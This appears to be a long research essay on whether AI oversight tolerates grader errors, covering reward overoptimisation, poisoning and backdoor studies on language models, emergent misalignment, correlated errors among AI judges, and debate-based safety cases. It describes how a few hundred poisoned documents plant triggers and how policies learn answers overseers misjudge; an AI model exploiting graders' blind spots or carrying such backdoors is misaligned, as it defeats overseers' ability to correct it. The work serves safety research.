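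Wolf and colleagues tested repeated correction in a small simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a much larger reward model took the place of human overseers. In each of four rounds, the larger model labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers retrained a smaller reward model and then the policy. Overoptimisation declined from round to round, most when they kept the pairs from all earlier rounds. For most versions of the procedure, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

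This supports the reply, but only for the reward model's own mistakes. The large model that supplied the labels also defined the true quality of the answers, so the simulated overseer never made a mistake. Human overseers do make mistakes, and correction has the opposite effect on flaws they can't see.

Suppose 0.9% of the starting model's answers have a visible flaw, which overseers recognise when they see it, and 0.1% have an invisible flaw, which they mistake for a strength. At first the reward model scores both kinds of answer highest. Best-of-500 then returns a flawed answer 99% of the time, and about a tenth of those have the invisible flaw. The overseers mark down the visible flaw, so the next reward model stops rewarding it. If the developer restarts from the original model, best-of-500 now returns an answer with the invisible flaw 39% of the time, up from 10%. If the second round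 starts from the first round's policy instead, it does so practically 100% of the time. Either way, the overseers favour the invisible flaw in their new labels, so the next reward model will be more confident in rewarding it.

People who make the reply generally accept that it requires overseers who are hard to fool. The regret bounds require a precise form of the same condition. In the theorem of Shi and colleagues, the limit ω has to hold for whatever policies the learner ends up using. If overseers misjudge 1% of ordinary answers and the policy learns to write only the kind they misjudge, nearly every later label is false, so ω is close to K and the bound permits a total loss. Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong usually describe ordinary answers, so they can't be used as the theorem's η.

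A developer can limit the shift by capping how much more likely training can make any answer. If no answer becomes more than T times as likely as under the starting model, the share of misjudged answers can grow from η to at most Tη. With T = 10 and η = 0.1%, that share is at most 1%, even if the overseers can't see the flaw. But the same cap applies to good answers, so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time could learn to solve it at most 10% of the time.

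## How do language models respond to a small amount of bad data?

Neural networks can learn well even when random labels far outnumber correct ones. But a few hundred bad documents can train a language model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears in its prompt, and wrong answers on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. Both results are compatible with the theorems, because the harm falls mainly on inputs that are rare or absent in the clean distribution. They also come from ordinary training, not the robust methods that the theorems describe.

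### Networks that learn from mostly random labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on a fixed number of correctly labelled images, to which they added more and more images with random labels:

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | over 85% |
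| ImageNet (photographs) | 5 | over 70%, counting any of the network's five best guesses |

At the highest noise level on MNIST, there are 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong digits gets about ten. A lead of one label in 101 was enough for the network to learn the right answer.

The result also held when the wrong labels favoured particular digits. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy stayed about as high as under uniform noise until the most common wrong label appeared nearly as often as the right one.

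More noise did require more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The theory of random flips suggests a similar factor of about 21, because the data needed grow with the inverse square of the correct label's lead in frequency over each wrong label, and that lead fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

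Rolnick and colleagues attribute their result to how training averages gradients. In a large batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. This noise therefore shortens the average gradient but hardly changes its direction. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as the noise increased.

Studies of random labels assumed that no adversary chose the wrong labels. The errors could depend on an image's true category but not on the image itself, so the right label remained the most common one for every kind of image. Reviewers who always pass code with a certain security hole violate this condition. Researchers disagree about how far results on random labels apply to real graders.

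### A few hundred bad documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested bad data that all teach a model the same behavior. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into each training set. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

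Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of bad documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It took 250 documents to work at every model size, and 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of bad examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

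Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed varied between runs. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release.

The number of bad examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make a model with 4 billion parameters secretly call a software tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 bad examples produced a backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. Attempts often succeeded with about 1,000 or more, but close to that threshold the outcome varied by chance from run to run.

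*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor for AI agents in a model of similar size. After pretraining, the model went through the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens were bad, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The lowest rate amounts to about 500,000 bad tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Each figure comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that enough bad data to make a model produce gibberish may be far too little to cause more complex behaviour in a finished assistant.

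### Why the theorems don't rule this out

The theorems limit the error on questions from the clean distribution. If 0.00016% of the examples are bad, the worst-case error of ERM is about 0.00032%, or one question in 300,000. A trigger phrase can be even rarer than that in ordinary text, so a model can misbehave every time the phrase appears and still meet the bound. The bounds for instance-targeted poisoning don't rule this out either, because they concern targets drawn from the clean distribution.

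This also explains why the number of bad examples matters for triggers, while their fraction matters for errors on ordinary questions. Suppose 3% of a company's answers contain a security hole and are correctly marked "incorrect", and an adversary adds 250 more answers with the hole, all marked "correct". If the company has 10,000 answers, 300 true marks count against the 250 false ones. If it has a million, 30,000 true marks do, and they easily outweigh the false ones. But if the adversary's answers all contain a trigger phrase that no genuine answer contains, no true marks count against them in either case.

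Overseers' blind spots resemble triggers in this respect, because no mark in the data contradicts them.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction η of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text, which is the kind of harm the theorems cover. They corrupted larger fractions than most studies of backdoors do.

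In a simple theory, the harm from bad data is proportional to η². Training on clean data takes the parameters to a smooth minimum of the error, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error. Bad data pull the parameters away from this minimum by a distance proportional to η, and the error rises with the square of that distance. Cutting η to a tenth would reduce the harm to a hundredth.

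In the experiments, the harm instead grew roughly as a non-integer power of η, and the exponent changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause this, because a learner that gives them more weight also gives the bad data more influence. This explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

### Why networks have room for a hidden rule

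*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows when a backdoor can be planted in a learner that uses ERM. Suppose a linear classifier evaluates code using several features, one of which counts an unusual comment that never appears in ordinary code. On clean data this feature is always zero, so its weight has no effect. If an adversary adds enough incorrect programs that contain the comment and are labeled "correct", ERM gives the feature a large positive weight. The classifier then accepts most programs with the comment but classifies ordinary code as before.

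Manoj and Blum call this unused freedom *memorisation capacity*. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on clean data. A backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity for the triggers available to the adversary is at least 1.

Suppose the true rule switches its verdict once as a program's quality score rises, but the learner can choose rules with up to 11 switches. Each hidden exception uses two switches, so a rule can contain at least five. Some linear classifiers can't have any hidden exceptions, because the clean data fill the whole input space and any change to the rule would change the verdict on some of the clean data. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so they can probably have many hidden exceptions.

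On the order of d/ε bad examples are enough to create a backdoor, where d is the VC dimension and ε is now the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. This number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which matches the experiments. But since d is huge for a large network, the formula doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough, or why larger models didn't need more.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, look for an explanation in how networks learn their own features. They compare a linear classifier, whose features are fixed, with a single artificial neuron that can learn a new feature. Let α be the strength of the trigger (how far it shifts an input) and η the fraction of one class that the adversary corrupts.

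In the linear classifier, the weight on the trigger is roughly proportional to ηα when η is small. The trigger shifts an input by α, so its effect on the verdict is about ηα². The neuron can also respond to the square of the shift, with a weight proportional to ηα², so that effect is about ηα⁴.

If η falls to a hundredth of its value, an attack on the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, while an attack on the neuron needs one only about three times as strong. In both cases accuracy on clean data changes only by order η², so the attack is hard to notice. In a test on data modelled on handwritten digits, with η = 1%, the same trigger worked 97% of the time on the neuron and 15% on the linear classifier.

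This result implies that small fractions of bad data are more dangerous, but it doesn't predict that a constant number of bad examples is enough at every dataset size. If the trigger's strength α is fixed, ηα⁴ reaches the necessary level only at a fixed fraction η, so the number of bad examples still has to grow with the dataset. Clean inputs in this model also vary in the direction of the trigger, so they partly contradict the hidden rule. In the example with the peculiar comment, no clean input contradicts the rule.

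### Clean data can strengthen the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name birds. When the user was called Michael, the training answers were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. After training on 600 such examples, the model answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got current bird names, the rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

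Without the clean examples, either the subject of birds or the name Michael could explain the old names. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then links the old style mainly to birds, which don't come up in the general questions. Once the data include modern answers to the same questions about birds, only the name Michael can explain the difference.

The bad examples can look harmless. In another experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. A copy of the original model never answered in German after training on these lists alone. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 that the model wrote without those instructions answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. None of the lists contained a German word, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

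With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were bad and disappeared when all were bad. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when the dataset is mixed with other data. The clean data have to resemble the bad data for this to happen, and adding unrelated instructions and answers weakened the effect.

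### Plainly wrong answers

Bad data can also have unexpected effects without a trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers with different shares of wrong ones, then asked it 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as safe limits, because other poisoning attacks work with much smaller fractions of bad data.

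The researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona", which was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model's own answers still showed no misalignment. A developer who tests only the answers could miss this change.

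The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it from a model previously trained on insecure code.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This is closer to oversight than training a model to copy wrong answers, and it also caused misalignment. But the grader favoured wrong answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what effect occasional grading mistakes would have.

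Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, warn that performance and safety can deteriorate badly once 10–25% of the fine-tuning answers are wrong. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call the effect of such fractions insignificant. Their measurements on GPT-4o support the milder statement:

| Wrong answers in the training data | Poor or harmful coding answers | Malicious answers after obviously wrong financial advice | Malicious answers after subtly wrong financial advice |
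|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

Before fine-tuning, 4% of GPT-4o's coding answers were already poor or harmful, so fine-tuning on data with 10–25% wrong answers made no clear difference. The paper reports identical rates of malicious answers after fine-tuning on health advice and on financial advice, probably because of a copying error, so we can't use them to check whether health advice has the lower threshold that Wang and colleagues found.

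The fine-tuned models' answers contained fewer mistakes than their training data. When half the coding answers in the training data were wrong, only 10% of the model's own answers were poor or harmful. This is probably because GPT-4o could already write good code, whereas the learners in the theorems start without any such ability. The model loses this advantage on tasks it hasn't already learned to do well.

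### Does stopping early help?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They trained each model twice and compared it with a version trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and they were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned once.

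The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, stopping early enough to avoid it would have kept at most 75% and 87% of the skill.

Reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect. All 12 models became misaligned, and no run avoided this while keeping 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein think the effect was stronger because medical advice is closer in meaning to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

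All the training answers in these runs were bad, so the runs don't show how a model would respond to a small fraction of bad answers. Early stopping also leaves the original mistake in place, because the model still learns to write insecure code. If overseers had rewarded such code because of a blind spot, stopping early might prevent malicious answers on other subjects, but the code would still have security holes. The developer also needs a test that detects the misalignment to know when to stop.

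### Gradient training is not a robust learner

None of these experiments used the robust learners from the theorems. Unlike the filter algorithm, standard training doesn't remove suspicious examples. It also doesn't look for a hypothesis that is acceptable whichever rule is true. Developers often cap the length of the gradient, which limits the damage in a single step but not the effect of many small steps in the same direction.

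The result of gradient training also depends on choices that don't affect ERM. ERM's result depends only on which examples are in the sample, so it would keep a backdoor that fits the bad examples even if the clean examples came last. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of the misalignment from GPT-4o by making the training steps much smaller, and the model still learned 97.7% of the task.

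The experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the theorems. A robust learner might have succeeded where ordinary training failed, and ordinary training's success with random labels doesn't guarantee that it would withstand an adversary.

Switching to a robust learner wouldn't automatically remove backdoors, because most of the guarantees cover only the clean distribution. Splitting the data among separate models and letting them vote can protect any input, but each model would have to be much smaller. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need more than 500 models. If these shared the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set, each would get about 520 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while a single model trained on all the data could have 13 billion.

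Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to removing enough of the bad examples from the training set. A method for either task yields a method for the other, although the new method may tolerate only half the fraction of bad data. Their proof assumes that the learner knows which changes to an input could serve as triggers. To apply the result to oversight, a developer would need a similar list of the flaws that overseers might miss.

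## Are the errors of human and AI graders a small and scattered minority?

The guarantees of robust learning theory hold only if the total share of false labels is below some limit, and the available evidence doesn't show that this share is low. One estimate is that about 25% of the labels in a popular preference dataset are false. Human and AI graders also make recognisable kinds of mistake, and AI graders from different companies tend to be wrong about the same questions, so a majority vote often fails to correct their errors.

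### How many preference labels are false?

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) mentions in passing that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels. It also estimates the share of false labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, without using any labels known to be correct.

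Their method, Hölder-DPO, modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into p, the probability that the model gives to the overseer's recorded choice. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 − p, so the labels with the lowest probability have the most influence, including many false ones. Hölder-DPO multiplies this influence by p^γ, usually with γ = 2. At p = 1%, the influence falls from 0.99 to about 0.0001, so the label has almost no effect.

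Since the training ignores such labels, it in effect fits only the clean share of the data, and the values of p show how large that share is. With γ = 2, the formula works out as

estimated η = 1 − (average of p × average of p²) / (average of p³).

If the model gives p = 1 to 75% of the labels and p = 0 to the rest, all three averages are 0.75 and the estimate is 25%. For HH, the estimate was also about 25%.

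The formula assumes that the correct model gives almost no probability to false labels, which is called the *tail assumption*. This suits pairs with a clear winner. If the better answer leads by 3, the correct model gives a flipped label a probability of 5%. If it leads by 1, the probability rises to 27%, and a flipped label is hard to tell from an ordinary label on a close pair.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels at random. On pairs of generated film reviews, its estimates of the flip rate were accurate up to 20%, but when the true rate was 40% they ranged from 24% to 44% depending on γ. On a cleaned version of HH, the estimates were nearly perfect. None of these tests involved systematic errors. If most reviewers make the same mistake, the method can fail as the filter algorithm does, by treating the few correct labels as the false ones.

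### Disagreement is not the same as error

Close calls can look like false labels too. Suppose no label is false, but half the pairs are toss-ups. The model gives those pairs p = 50% and is certain about the rest. The formula then gives an estimate of 17%.

Something similar may have happened with HH. Among the pairs that the method removed, Fujisawa and colleagues often found that the model should have refused the request, but both answers supplied the information. When both answers are bad, neither is clearly the right choice, so different overseers choose differently. Removing the suspect pairs improved the results of several training methods. That suggests the pairs were bad training data, but not that a quarter of the labels were false.

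The corruption rate η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, while reports of inconsistent labels measure disagreement. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and two overseers disagree on 25% of pairs. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 12.5%. They could both be wrong on the other 75%, so the average could be as high as 87.5%. The disagreement rate therefore gives a lower limit on error, but the theorems require an upper limit. If η is 25%, the ERM bound of 2η is 50%, the same error rate as random guessing between two answers.

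AI graders have error rates in a similar range on some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On average, they chose the reference answer in 92% of comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but in only 71% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Some of the disagreements in the other 29% may be due to close calls or mistakes in the reference labels.

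### Does tolerance of random labels make predictable errors harmless?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that human raters' errors are regular, predictable and simple to describe, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learned perfectly from the ratings would value whatever fools the raters. Yudkowsky expects that a powerful system would kill the raters if it maximised what it had learned to value.

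Networks have learned to read digits even when random labels far outnumbered correct ones. One objection is that biased ratings should therefore reduce performance somewhat without leading to disaster. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the correct label was still the most common one in those experiments. When one wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. If most raters choose the wrong label for some kind of question, a network will presumably learn that wrong label.

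The critics answer that labelling a fifth of all 1s as 7s is also a regular error, yet it does networks little harm. The defenders reply that the network may well learn that a 1 has a 20% chance of the label "7", but it outputs only the most likely label, which hides what it learned. This can't be the full explanation, because accuracy fell somewhat before the two labels were equally common.

The defenders are right that these experiments don't test Yudkowsky's claim. A reward model is also more sensitive to label errors than a digit classifier, because the size of its scores matters as well as their order. Suppose secure code should score 3 points higher than code with a security hole, so that reviewers who notice the hole prefer the secure code 95% of the time. If random errors reverse 40% of the verdicts on such pairs, the secure code still wins 59% of comparisons, but its lead shrinks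 to about 0.4 points. Code with the hole would then score higher if it had a cosmetic advantage worth 0.5 points.

But the theorems can still hold when raters' errors are regular, because an agnostic adversary's false rule can be perfectly regular too. They require only that the kinds of answer raters misjudge make up, in total, at most a fraction η of the clean distribution.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the fraction of wrong grades doesn't stay small, as when a policy trained to maximise ratings learns to write answers that raters misjudge. The critics' best reply is that developers keep the policy close to its starting model, though this also limits how much it can improve.

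A capable learner also doesn't copy every mistake in its labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained strong models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from weak models with 1 to 3 billion. The strong models correctly answered 72% of the test questions that their weak supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on true labels got right, presumably because of what they had learned in pretraining. This partly supports the critics, though 28% is a lot of mistakes for questions within the models' ability. The experiment also didn't test the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which a model is trained to maximise its supervisor's approval.

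### Evaluators who defer to the system

The answer an evaluator is checking can itself cause the evaluator to make errors. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from or into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

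GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them. After about 16 hours of research each, they were therefore no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research increased participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. Some participants explained that they had found nothing against an answer and took this as support for it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the extra research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

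An earlier experiment with 192 people had a similar result. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, accuracy was highest when people answered without talking to the model. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its evaluators can.

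These experiments used older models, simple aids and evaluators who weren't experts, so better methods of oversight may avoid the problem. But they show how η can be misleading. If overseers mark every answer "correct" and the model is right 75% of the time, η is 25%. If a later model is right 99% of the time, η falls to 1%, even though the overseers still catch no mistakes and their marks contain no information.

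AI graders have biases of their own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its comparison, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed. At most one of two opposite verdicts can be right, so the judge's average error rate over both orders is at least 7%. Shuffling the order makes this error nearly random, so more data can make up for it. But shuffling doesn't remove the preference for longer answers that the stronger judges also showed to some degree.

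### How a vote can make shared errors worse

Developers often ask several graders and take the majority verdict. If each grader is wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, the vote corrects most of them. Suppose instead that one answer in eight has a subtle security hole, and that each grader misjudges 80% of those answers and no others. Each grader is still wrong on 10% of answers overall.

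| Number of graders | Wrong verdicts if errors are scattered | Wrong verdicts if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 12.3% |

False marks are a small minority overall but a majority on answers with the hole, so adding votes makes the wrong verdict on those answers more likely. If a fraction η of all marks is false, a majority vote can be wrong on nearly 2η of the questions, which happens when slightly more than half the marks on each of those questions are false. A developer who wrongly assumed that graders make errors independently would underestimate the error rate of a majority vote of nine graders by a factor of more than 100.

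AI graders are often closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. With independent errors at the same rates, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

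Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ is 0.39, so nine judges supply about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges like these can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the right answers.

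The true answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and on some questions they split almost evenly among the three options. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But differences in question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it shares the mistake, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

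Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of models by how far their agreement exceeds what their accuracy predicts. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they did so on 91% instead, they would be halfway from 82% to 100%, for a score of 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy.

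If the three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested each had an accuracy of 92% and erred independently, their majority vote would be wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench comparisons. It was actually wrong on 6.7%. Leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Much weaker judges made different mistakes, but a panel of strong and weak judges was slightly less accurate on this test than the three strongest alone.

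Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the overlap, because accurate judges would all contradict a false label. The correlation between these judges' errors was 0.56, so two of them both erred on about 5% of comparisons, compared with the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent. A few per cent of false reference labels could explain much of the difference. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for weaker judges, which make far more mistakes of their own.

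In practice, voting often adds little. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions a correct answer was among the votes but did not win. A few trusted labels, if available, can help a developer detect errors that graders share.

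### The mistakes that training leaves behind

The errors in these studies mostly come from models that nobody had trained to satisfy the graders. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers would miss ten of them. If training removes 95% of the mistakes that reviewers catch and none of the others, about 15 remain. Reviewers still miss ten, so the corruption rate stays at 1%, but they now miss about two thirds of the model's mistakes instead of a tenth. If training also rewards the missed mistakes, they become more common and η rises.

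The example assumes that learning to avoid visible mistakes doesn't make a model more careful about invisible ones. It might make the model more careful, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't measure this directly on tasks where they can't recognise a correct answer. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. In AI safety, developers may discover an error only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

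Shared errors also matter when developers combine several pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If each paper has an independent 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are is about one in 170,000. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its failure would invalidate them all, the chance is at least 10%. Errors in a group of papers can be dependent even when no two papers' errors are correlated, so a pairwise measure like φ could miss the dependence.

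### When the whole objective is wrong

Correct labels don't guarantee a good objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) attributes the problem to the *proxy*, the measurable goal that stands in for what people want. A self-driving car that accurately imitates human drivers will roll through stop signs as they do. Small improvements in imitating routine driving can also hide a failure to avoid rare hazards.

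Their framework, *Aligned-PAC*, uses a distribution over many proxies instead of a single goal. Each proxy has a loss function (a measure of how bad an output is), a distribution of examples and a limit on the average loss. For code, one proxy could measure whether programs run and another whether they contain security holes. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system exceeds the loss limit of a randomly drawn proxy. Doing better than necessary on one proxy can't make up for exceeding the limit on another, and a rare danger can have its own proxy.

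A developer can test a finished system on new proxies. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the developer wants at most 5% of requirements to exceed their limits by more than 0.1. The test uses 120 proxies with 35 examples each. A system that misses this target has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

This guarantee needs a distribution of proxies that faithfully represents what people want, and the new proxies must be drawn independently from it. The training theorem makes stronger assumptions, namely that some model in the class satisfies practically every requirement by a margin, and that the developer has a learning method that gets close to the best possible result for any weighting of the proxies. Even then, the theorem covers only the proxies used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies a learner must train on before its success extends to new ones.

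Aligned-PAC also assumes that developers can measure each loss correctly, so false labels remain a problem. If the same reviewers judge the examples for every proxy and all miss the same security hole, a system with that hole in its code can still pass all 120 tests. More proxies would help only if some used graders or tests that could catch the hole.

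## Can debate tolerate human errors in unknown places?

If overseers share mistakes that nobody has located, a developer could try to keep verdicts from depending on a small set of their answers. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this in debates between AI systems. In theory, it stops false claims from winning if human errors are rare enough. But it also makes many true claims lose, and people who seldom err on ordinary questions may err often on the ones debaters choose.

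### How a debate reaches a human

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and the developer rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, this training should favour honesty.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is in use. The human can check that without reading the rest of the code.

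If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the argument is six levels deep, checking all of it takes a million human answers. A debate follows one path and needs only the answer at the end of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation with a million elementary steps, a judge has to inspect at most about 23 bits of the debate. This saves a lot of human effort, but a single wrong answer can decide the result.

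### What the safety case sketch assumes about people

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an isolated datacentre. Debate training limits the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, and further training keeps that share low during use. The sketch treats every remaining error as if it did the greatest possible harm, because a scheming agent might misbehave exactly where human judges can't detect it. It therefore requires a low-stakes setting, where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

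The case for honesty rests on comparing debate with the full examination, in which human judges settle every branch. Good debaters should reach the same result with a fraction of the work. But if people regularly misjudge some kind of question, the full examination can give a false answer, and a perfect debate would reproduce it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

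They also assume that a model imitating human judges would decide the debates, and the imitation may be inaccurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief. Debate helped people correct themselves but didn't help weaker models. A simulated judge might therefore keep a mistake that a human judge would have dropped.

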